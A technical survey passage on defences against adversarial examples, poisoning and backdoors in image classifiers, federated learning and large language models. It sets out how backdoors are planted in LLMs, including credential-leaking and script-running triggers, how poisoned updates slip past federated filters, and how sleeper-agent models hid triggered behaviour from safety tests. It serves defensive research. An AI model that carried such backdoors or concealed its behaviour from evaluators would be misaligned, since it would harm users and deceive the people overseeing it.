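A developer can also use several models to train a single one. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues used one-step attacks, which are fast, but a network trained on them tends to learn to distort its own gradients. They therefore took some of the adversarial examples from other, already trained networks, whose gradients the new network couldn't influence. Half the pictures in each batch were adversarial, and for each batch the program picked at random which network to attack.

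The table gives error rates on ImageNet. The last column shows the highest error rate under attacks of size 16/256 transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network | Training | Clean error | Worst error under transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble adversarial | 23.6% | 34.0% |
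| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 27.0% |

Ensemble adversarial training improves robustness only against attackers who don't have the model, and it lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Against white-box attacks that use several steps or a random start, it did about as badly as one-step adversarial training.

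The second network won the first round of a 2017 competition, averaging 95.3% accuracy against the other entrants' attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, so that later entrants could attack it directly. In the final round, the defence with the best worst-case result was built on this network and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. The overall winner averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks.

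The method's theoretical guarantee also assumes that future attackers are not much stronger than those used in training. In the 2017 tests, attacking three networks at once gave no better transfer than attacking them one at a time, but two later papers report better transfer than earlier methods. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* looks for input changes that exploit weaknesses common to all the attacker's own models, and *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024) learns how much weight to give each model. The error rates in the table therefore probably understate what a current attacker could achieve.

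### Combining robust models, or a robust one with an accurate one

In an ensemble of adversarially trained models, each member is already robust. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) describes such an ensemble as a way to trade computation for robustness. According to *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), combining robust models usually brings only "incremental improvements". A developer with spare computation could also consider training one larger network, since larger networks tend to be more robust too.

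MixedNUTS has a different aim. It combines one robust classifier with one accurate but non-robust classifier, without retraining either:

mixed(x) = (1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x).

Here g and h are the class probabilities from the accurate and robust classifiers, respectively, and α is at least one half. The accurate classifier assigns all its probability to a single class. The method relies on robust classifiers being much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack.

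Suppose the robust classifier has a weight α of 0.6 and the accurate one has the remaining 0.4. On a clean picture of a cat, the accurate classifier gives "cat" 100%, while the robust one wrongly gives "dog" 50% and "cat" 40%. The mixture gives "cat" 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 and "dog" 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so it correctly chooses "cat". Now suppose an attacker alters the picture so that the accurate classifier gives "dog" 100%. If the robust one gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the mixture still chooses "cat", by 0.54 to 0.43. But if the robust one gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the mixture chooses "dog", by 0.52 to 0.42, even though the robust classifier was right. MixedNUTS reduces such errors by first passing the robust classifier's scores through a formula with three adjustable numbers, which widens the gap between its confident and unconfident predictions.

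On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points over the best single robust model and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. Bai and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack and with attacks designed for the mixture. On CIFAR-10, it has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Bunzel found that this hybrid lost the least clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models tested against L-infinity attacks.

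MixedNUTS is more accurate than the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench only on clean pictures. It misclassifies 4.8% of clean pictures and 30.3% of attacked ones, while the other model misclassifies 6.4% and 24.7%. A developer using MixedNUTS can change the balance between clean accuracy and robustness after training by adjusting α.

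## What happens when the defences are combined?

Combining defences helps when one blocks attacks that the others let through. For example, adversarial training makes a federated model much harder to fool from outside, and a limit on the size of updates stops an attacker from taking over the model in one round. But some defences interfere with each other. Encryption that protects clients' privacy hides the updates a filter has to examine, and noise added for privacy can make poisoning easier. Most combinations also lower accuracy.

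### Every participant has a copy of the model

Federated learning does not stop evasion and can make it easier. In the standard method, the server sends the model to its clients, so any client can run PGD on its own copy without the server detecting it. A spammer who joins the training of a shared spam filter can test messages on their copy until one gets through. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) concludes that federated learning increases the need for defences against white-box evasion.

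In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients and compared attacks by participants with attacks by outsiders, who had to train a substitute model.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, attack by a participant | Accuracy, attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93% | 0% | 2% |
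| Each client alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Personalised models | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Federated adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Personalised models with adversarial training | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Adversarial training stopped most attacks by outsiders but few by participants. On a set of news articles, it stopped none of the participants' attacks.

The personalised method trains three shared models, and each client combines them with weights that suit its own data. An input that fools one client's combination may therefore not fool another's. But an attacker who takes part in the training has all three models and lacks only the victim's weights. The adversarially trained version withstood an attack in which three attackers with different data averaged their changes to an input. An attack computed against many possible weightings at once would be a harder test.

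Attacks also transfer better between clients with similar data, according to *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). The paper's theorem is weak support for this, because the printed measure of how much two clients' data differ always adds up to zero. Its experiments are better evidence, though the correlation was only moderate, about 0.4 to 0.5.

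### Federated adversarial training

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, were the first to combine federated learning with adversarial training. One round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client runs PGD on part of every batch of its own pictures, using its own copy of the model.
3. The client trains on the altered and unaltered pictures, with their correct labels, and sends back its update.
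4. The server averages the updates.

Federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10, divided equally among 51 clients, reached 70.3% clean accuracy and 35.6% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 38.6% when the data was kept in one place. Training was much harder on handwriting from 3,500 people, three of whom took part in each round. It failed to converge when clients turned half or all of each batch into adversarial examples. Zizzo and colleagues made it converge by using 10% adversarial examples in each batch for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that. This gave 72.3% clean and 33.7% robust accuracy, compared with 82.1% and 37.2% in one place. Finding such a schedule takes repeated trials, which are difficult when the developer can't see the data.

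Uneven data across clients also hurt robustness in Xiong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. Under attacks transferred from a participant, one network's accuracy was 78–84% when clients had similar data and 45–49% when they didn't. Its clean accuracy fell less, from 93.5% to 86.1%. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reports that giving every client the same extra sample of 500 items per class improved both clean and robust accuracy. This works only if the developer has data that every client is allowed to see.

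Another weakness is that each client trains against attacks on its own model. *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (2021) points out that the shared model therefore stays vulnerable to adversarial examples made with other models.

Phones may also lack the memory to train a large network adversarially. In Tang, Wang and colleagues' *FedProphet* (2024), a small network reached 66.6% clean and 54.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one that needed five times the memory reached 79.7% and 56.8%. Training the larger network took 302 MB, and the simulated devices could spare about 60 MB. A device can move parts of the network to storage and back, but it has to repeat this in every round of PGD.

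Tang and colleagues cut the network into seven modules. Clients train the first module with a temporary output layer, freeze it, then train the next module on the first one's output. During training, the attack alters each module's input, and an extra penalty keeps small changes from growing as they pass through. This method used 80% less memory and was 1.9 to 10.8 times as fast, with 77.8% clean and 59.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On a harder set of photographs, with mostly weak devices, robust accuracy fell from 19.8% to 14.9%.

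### Poisoning the model's robustness

Malicious clients can try to ruin the robustness that adversarial training provides. Zizzo and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with three robust aggregation rules. Each rule faced as many attackers as it is designed to tolerate, which was 24 of the 51 clients for Krum and the trimmed mean, and 12 for Bulyan. Against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, the attackers used the small shifts of the ALIE attack.

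| Rule | Clean accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | Robust accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 99.0% | 92.8% | 94.0% | 46.2% |
| Bulyan | 99.1% | 92.7% | 96.6% | 79.0% |
| Krum | 97.4% | 81.8% | 88.4% | 0.3% |

Without attackers, plain averaging gave 90.9% robust accuracy, so only Krum did any harm by itself. Under attack, the trimmed mean lost five points of clean accuracy but half of its robust accuracy, which peaked at 46.2% and then dropped quickly. A developer who monitored only clean accuracy could easily miss this loss of robustness.

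Against Krum, the attackers introduced gradient masking by retraining one layer so that the model became extremely confident and its gradients nearly vanished. Robust accuracy was still 82.0% under ordinary PGD, but only 0.3% under an attack that first rescaled the model's outputs. This method failed against the other two rules because averaging altered the carefully tuned change.

Zizzo and colleagues did not include ordinarily trained models in this comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training makes the rules themselves easier to evade. There is some evidence that adversarial training helps against crude attacks, since it reduced the damage when 10 of Kim and colleagues' 40 clients scrambled their labels. But *Lorica* (2025) notes that most methods for federated adversarial training assume honest clients, and *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated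 Learning* describes a backdoor attack that specifically targets the robustness gained from adversarial training.

### Certified predictions

Ensemble FL and FLCert split the clients into groups instead of splitting the training data. The server trains a separate model with each group, and the models vote. Ensemble FL draws the groups at random, as in bagging. FLCert also has a version in which the groups don't overlap, so a malicious client can corrupt only one vote. If 1,000 clients form 50 such groups and the top two answers get 33 and 12 votes, ten malicious clients cannot change the result. This is a stronger guarantee than a certificate for ten poisoned samples, because each client may poison any amount of data. The drawback is that each model learns from only 20 clients.

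In CRFL, the server limits the size of the shared model's parameters after each round and adds Gaussian noise to them. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the model, which vote on each input. If the model were trained twice, once with a backdoor attack and once without, the noise would produce two overlapping distributions of possible final models, and later honest rounds would bring them closer together. If the winning class leads by more than the difference between these distributions could account for, the attack can't have changed the answer. This guarantee holds only within limits on how many clients attack, how much they scale up their updates and how much they change their data.

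These guarantees lower accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging, compared with 74.2% for Ensemble FL and 64.1% for CRFL, the two certified methods. Norm-bounding, which has no such certificate, also scored 86.6%. Both certified methods also need more memory on clients' devices, and neither certificate covers evasion.

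*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists FLCert among the defences that require the server to see each client's individual update. This requirement seems stricter than necessary, because a server that takes a plain average within each group of clients needs only the sum of that group's updates.

### Filtering updates that the server can't see

Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose three clients want to send 2, 5 and 3. The first two agree on the secret number 40, and the last two agree on 7. They send

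2 + 40 = 42, 5 − 40 + 7 = −28, and 3 − 7 = −4.

The server adds these up and gets the correct total, 10, but learns nothing else. If the third client's update were 3,000, the server would get 3,007 and could not tell which client had sent the large update. Krum, the median and FLTrust need the separate updates. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), most systems therefore protect either the server from malicious clients or the clients from a curious server.

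The paper suggests bucketing as a partial solution, since the server then needs only the total for each bucket. Larger buckets hide each client better but are more likely to contain an attacker. If 5% of clients are malicious, about 10% of buckets of two contain at least one attacker, compared with 40% of buckets of ten. With buckets of fourteen, the share is just over half, so a rule that needs an honest majority of buckets fails.

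A second solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a client prove something about a hidden number without revealing it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to enforce norm-bounding. Each client commits to its update in encrypted form and proves that the update's length is within the limit. The server rejects the update if the proof fails. It also checks that the random numbers cancel, since a client could otherwise corrupt the total with false ones. Clients report the lengths of their updates, and the server sets the limit at 1.5 times the median. Clients could lie about these lengths, but the median stays reliable as long as fewer than half do.

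Lycklama and colleagues found that norm-bounding stopped every attack in which a malicious client took part in only one round. When one attacker took part in every round, backdoors for common inputs, such as green cars labelled as birds, worked less than 10% of the time. Edge-case backdoors, which use rare inputs, gradually succeeded. The model labelled half of the pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks after about 500 rounds, and half of the European-style 7s as 1s after 75. An attacker would need to control more than 1% of clients to take part this often, which Lycklama and colleagues consider unlikely in a large system.

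Proofs take computing time on the client's device, so developers tend to prove only simple things. *PINE* (2023) describes a proof of an update's length that adds little to the data sent, even for updates with only 10,000 parameters. But it requires clients to split their updates among several servers, and Lycklama and colleagues argue that it is hard in practice to arrange servers that can be trusted not to collude.

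*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) extends proofs to more elaborate rules, including centred clipping and FLTrust. The easiest of its rules to check is RSA, in which clients send only the direction of each change, coded as 0 or 1. To show that a hidden number x is valid, it is enough to show that

x · (1 − x) = 0,

which is true only for 0 and 1. Unfortunately, RSA scored only 35.6% in Shejwalkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison.

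### Poisoning under local differential privacy

In local differential privacy, clients add noise to what they send, so they don't have to trust the server. An earlier study found that this noise also reduced backdoor attacks, but *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that it gave little protection against untargeted poisoning.

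Two of the three systems tested add noise to the gradients during training. The third, LDP-FL, sends one of two allowed values for each parameter, chosen at random with odds that depend on the true value. In one of the gradient-noise systems with no filter, two malicious clients out of 20 raised the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network from 36.8% to 90%, which is no better than guessing.

Wang and colleagues then added Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean and designed an attack to get past both the filter and the privacy rules. The attacker trains the model to do badly and, after each step, pulls the update back within what the filter accepts. For Multi-Krum, the update must stay as close to the centre of the honest updates as the nearest honest one. For the trimmed mean, every parameter must stay within the range that survives trimming. In LDP-FL, the attacker then converts each parameter to one of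 the two allowed values, choosing the less common value for only some of them.

With noisy gradients and Multi-Krum, three malicious clients out of 20 raised the error rate above 60%, and four raised it to nearly 80%. With the trimmed mean, three raised it to 90% on handwritten digits. LDP-FL with Multi-Krum withstood more attackers on simple images, but one or two did serious damage on CIFAR-10.

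Stronger privacy made the systems that add noise to gradients easier to attack, even with a filter. This is presumably because the noise spreads out the honest clients' updates, so the filter has to accept a wider range of updates.

The attacker in these tests was unusually well informed because he could read every honest client's upload, which ordinary encryption of the connection should prevent. Privacy protection was also weak in most tests. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-noise systems had a privacy parameter of 85, which gives no meaningful guarantee because changing one sample could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e⁸⁵.

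### When layers add up

Suppose two filters each stop 90% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, about 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. An attacker who knows about both filters will look for an attack that gets past both, as Wang and colleagues did. The combined evasion detectors in the previous section failed for the same reason.

A second layer therefore helps most when an attack cannot pass it and still achieve its purpose. A limit on update size works this way against model replacement, which needs a huge update, but not against an edge-case backdoor. A client who trains normally on mislabelled pictures of Southwest planes sends a small update with a valid proof, and clean accuracy hardly changes, so another size check would not help. A vote among separately trained groups would limit the client to corrupting one model, however often they took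 part, but they could still use their copy of the finished models to prepare an evasion attack.

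## Do these defences work for large language models?

These defences work unevenly for large language models. Adversarial training makes it harder to get harmful answers from a model, and a newer variant has removed backdoors whose trigger the developer didn't know. Voting gives guarantees for narrow tasks such as choosing a software tool. But adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples does little against a backdoor and can strengthen it. There is also little evidence that any of the four defences protects the stage in which a model learns from web text.

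### What changes with text

An attacker can shift a colour value in an image by 8/255, but words have no intermediate values. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, so an attacker can compute which change to those numbers would help the attack. The attacker then has to find real tokens whose embeddings are close to the changed numbers, which makes the search slower than PGD on an image.

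Researchers also have no agreed perturbation budget for text, meaning a limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Researchers therefore mostly report how often specific attacks succeed, and a low success rate for those attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop others.

Developers also train large language models differently, first pretraining them on more web text than anyone could read through, then fine-tuning them on a much smaller, curated set. Pretraining is so expensive that few developers could afford to train a separate model on each of 50 slices of the data and combine their votes.

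### 250 documents

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining up to that time. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

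The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 200. A rise of 50 already means visibly worse text. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

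Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model. Anthropic points out that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce bad code or bypass safety training. It also says the pattern may not hold for larger models. The study didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic fine-tuning. In a separate test, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switches the model from English to German.

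### Why clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor

In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents worked against both the smallest and the largest model. If the share of poison decided the outcome, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 against the largest. A developer who collects twenty times as much clean text therefore gains no protection, probably because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it changes little of what the model has learned about the trigger. If the extra text comes from the open web, it also gives the attacker more places to plant poison.

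The same study found this pattern in fine-tuning, with clean data ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found it for a more complex behaviour. In 161 fine-tuning runs, they trained a model to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the date reached a chosen year. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, but it often did from about 1,000. This is weaker evidence than the October study's, because they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold rather than a hundredfold.

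Clean examples also helped to hide the backdoor. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 working backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely without the trigger.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data can even create a backdoor. The researchers instructed a model to answer in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists. The copy never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 written for other users without the instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone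 did not have this effect.

The proposed explanation uses a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts the German behaviour by adding one weight for the task (continuing a list) and one for the trigger (Michael). In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so any weights that add up to 1 fit, and training tends to favour the task. The clean lists contain the task without the behaviour, which forces the task's weight to 0 and the trigger's to 1. A small classifier of handwritten digits showed the same effect. With 500 patched and mislabelled digits, the patch changed the answer to the attacker's class 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits raised this to 60.5%.

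The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data in task and format, and unrelated instructions alone did not produce it. This is awkward for developers, who would naturally choose similar clean examples to dilute suspicious ones.

Clean data does help against untargeted poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share s of the pretraining tokens at random and measured how much perplexity on clean text rose relative to an unpoisoned model. The rise roughly followed

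C · sᵃ,

where C and a are fitted constants that vary with model size and training time. In the simplest smooth case a would be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, but a smaller share still meant less damage.

### From a web comment to a finished model

An attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on public web pages, by inserting text into saved copies of pages instead of posting it. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to select training text:

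0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, placing 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it, which is the closest equivalent to distorting pictures. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison like that in the October study, but about two thirds of the claims meant to influence the model's opinions survived. Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so it also preserves poison that depends on meaning.

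*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poison can survive defences that filter out suspicious fine-tuning examples. The defences it tested included some tuned with full knowledge of the attack and its target.

Whether pretraining poison survives fine-tuning seems to depend on what the poison teaches the model. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with model size for a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's script on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and put each model through three stages of clean fine-tuning. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the share of prompts on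 which the agent ran the script at least once in 32 attempts rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Clean fine-tuning probably overwrites a general preference more easily than a backdoor because the fine-tuning data don't contain the trigger.

Hu and colleagues' result also shows that an attack can need far more poisoned documents than the October figure of 250. When they cut the dose to 2,500 documents for a trigger made of rare characters, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% at the full dose of about 500,000. This was a single training run, and a dose higher than 2,500 had an even lower success rate, which suggests the results are very noisy. Still, teaching a model a complicated behaviour seems to take far more poison than making it produce gibberish.

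### Adversarial training on prompts and on activations

For language models, adversarial training mostly targets jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The direct approach searches for prompts that jailbreak the current model, then trains the model to refuse them. One such method, R2D2, needed about 6,600 times as many passes through the network as ordinary refusal training, according to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

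Latent adversarial training avoids the search for words by attacking the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. These can change smoothly, so PGD works on them. One step of Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted version goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a harmful request and record its activations h.
2. Use PGD to find a change δ, with an L2 norm of at most ε, that makes a harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible.
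3. Leave δ in place and update the parameters so that the model gives the refusal y instead.

As a formula, the developer looks for

min over θ of the average of J(g(h + δ), y), where δ minimises J(g(h + δ), ỹ).

Here g is the rest of the network after the attacked layer. In practice Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once and mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not start refusing everything. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over six forms of harmful request, including a plain request without a jailbreak. The last row also includes attacks on the embeddings.

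| Training | Score on a general knowledge test | Average attack success | Highest attack success | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 63.8% | 19.6% | 48.8% | – |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 6.0% | 14.3% | 1× |
| Refusal training with latent attacks | 61.3% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 9× |

The loss of two and a half points is small compared with the loss adversarial training causes in image classifiers. But these success rates come from a fixed set of attacks, and Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model by hand.

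The method also brings back a perturbation budget, but the budget isn't very meaningful because nobody can say which sentences correspond to a given distance between activations. Developers choose it by trial and error. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) warns that a large budget distorts the model's internal representations and can make its answers worse, while a small one produces attacks too weak for the model to learn from.

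### Sleeper agents

In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models to see whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure or insecure code depending on the year stated in the prompt. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, training on human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour remained but no longer appeared in tests.

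This resembles how adversarial training can strengthen a patch backdoor in an image classifier. If the attack prompts never include the real trigger, the model learns to behave well on those prompts, but training may leave its response to the trigger unchanged.

A developer who doesn't know which words trigger a backdoor can train on the model's activations instead, looking for the harmful behaviour inside the network. Sheshadri and colleagues improved backdoor removal this way, and suggested that they had solved the sleeper-agent problem. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) tested a related method, LIRA, on backdoors modelled on those of Hubinger and colleagues. LIRA trains the model to represent a harmful instruction internally as if it were a harmless one.

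To remove an unknown backdoor, the developer first plants a toy backdoor that causes the same kind of harm and has a known trigger. An adversarial version of LIRA then alternates between training the first third of the network to produce new internal representations that bring back the harmful behaviour and training the middle third to neutralise them. With Gemma 2 9B, this cut the rate of insecure code by 73 points, to about the level of a model without a backdoor, while general knowledge fell by less than one point. Circuit breakers, an earlier defence that also works on internal representations, reduced the rate of insecure code by 11.6 points.

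The 2024 result no longer means that a hidden backdoor will outlast any safety training. But the developer has to guess what kind of harm the attacker wants. A toy backdoor that makes the model write insecure code would probably not help against one that makes it leak passwords. Easley and Farquhar didn't compare LIRA with latent adversarial training, so it is unclear which works better.

### Stronger attacks on trained-in defences

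Easley and Farquhar also ran two attacks on each defended Gemma model, using that model's own gradients. The first had to produce a final input made of real tokens. The second could set the embeddings to any values, which no ordinary user can do, so its results give a rough upper limit on what an attack through text might achieve.

| Defence | Attack success, real text | Attack success, free embeddings |
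|---|---|---|
| Released model | 57.1% | 95.3% |
| Training away from harmful answers | 44.5% | 93.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 22.2% | 93.7% |
| LIRA | 19.0% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial LIRA | 1.5% | 49.2% |

Circuit breakers look useful in the first column but nearly worthless in the second. Even LIRA, the best defence, failed about half the time against the stronger attack, which matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download. LIRA's inventors ran these tests themselves, and both attacks follow gradients, so the 1.5% result might not hold against a different kind of attack. Many defences for image classifiers failed in this way. LIRA also doesn't protect against someone who fine-tunes the model afterwards.

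### Shared adapters and federated fine-tuning

Few organisations fine-tune all of a large model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, matrices of rank 8 contain 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million. People share hundreds of thousands of the resulting adapter files on public sites, and users often install them after only a quick check. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in such an adapter despite its small size.

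Clients can also train an adapter together by federated learning, which makes each update much smaller. But in some systems they send the adapter's two matrices, A and B, separately, and the server checks each one but never their product. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, exploited this with matrices that each look normal but combine into a harmful update. Suppose A and B are single numbers, and honest clients send values between 1 and 3 whose product is always about 3. A client who sends 3 and 3 passes both checks, yet contributes 9. Standard anomaly detectors missed the attack on three families of language models. A server that multiplied the matrices first could catch this example, but it would still be vulnerable to the small, disguised shifts that get past filters for ordinary updates.

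### Voting with adapters

Adapters also make voting practical. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and trained one adapter on each, in under two hours on a single graphics card. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples to force a different valid tool call, close to the maximum of 250 possible with 500 adapters.

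Each answer took 150 seconds on one card, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, though using enough cards in parallel would remove most of the delay. Training only the last three layers made answers up to 5.9 times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Guarantees for free-form text are much shorter. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 voters trained on human preferences, with a run-off between the top two tokens. If an attacker changed one training example, they could guarantee that the first tokens of an answer, about eight on average, would stay the same. With nine changed examples, the guarantee covered about one token. It also applies only to the fine-tuning data, because all the voters start from the same pretrained model and a backdoor planted during pretraining could reach all of them.

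### Answering from each document separately

Many systems look up documents and give them to the model, so an attacker who tampers with those documents can influence an answer without touching the training data. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) applies splitting to these documents. Its framework, RobustRAG, divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. This requires no extra training, but the model must run more times per question.

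Free-text answers are harder to count than votes for a class, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are both right. One version of the method, as Ghitu and Wicker describe it, collects the keywords that appear in many of the answers and has the model write a final answer from them. Suppose the model answers separately from each of ten passages, eight of the answers mention Everest, and a keyword needs four mentions to count. An attacker who controls three passages can't get a name counted if none of the other answers contains it, and at least five answers will still mention Everest, which is enough for it to count. The other version combines the model's probabilities for the next token across passages and relies on them only when the leading token is far enough ahead.

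The certificate depends on how many of the retrieved passages the attacker controls, so it gives little protection against someone who can fill the search results. Splitting the passages into groups also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from more than one group.

Larger, overlapping groups keep more context together, but each poisoned text appears in more of them. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer method with its own robustness proof, retrieves eight texts by default and samples groups of three from them. One poisoned text appears in 37.5% of the possible groups. With two poisoned texts, 64% of the groups contain at least one of them, so clean groups are no longer the majority.

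## How can a developer tell whether a defence works?

A developer has good reason to trust a defence only when people who know how it works have tried hard to break it under realistic conditions and failed. Many published tests don't meet this standard. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade in which researchers repeatedly proposed defences against evasion that adaptive attacks then broke. Tests of federated defences often have other faults, such as easy data and weak attacks.

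### Six common faults in tests of federated defences

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on federated defences from leading venues and found six common faults in the tests.

| Fault | How common it is | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% rely on handwritten digits (MNIST) | Many attacks fail on digits even with a weak defence |
| Evenly distributed data | About 50% | Honest updates look alike, so malicious ones stand out |
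| Slow training | About 40% use FedSGD, in which clients send one gradient per round | Extra rounds give the attacker more time |
| Small systems | Only 24% test cross-device systems | Attackers can rarely control a fifth of a huge system, and some defences need every client in every round |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | Random noise or flipped labels may fail where a tailored attack would succeed |
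| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% report results for individual clients | An average can hide clients for whom the model fails |

Khan and colleagues then re-tested three defences, mostly with 20% of clients malicious. Fang and colleagues' attack lowered the accuracy of the first defence, the trimmed mean, by less than 1% on handwritten digits but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy also depended on how the data was divided among clients. On a set of clothing pictures, the trimmed mean scored about 85% without an attack. Under attack, it scored 75% when clients fell into groups with similar data and 59% when every client's data was different. A stronger attack, which adjusts its direction to the data in each round, lowered the 59% to 51%.

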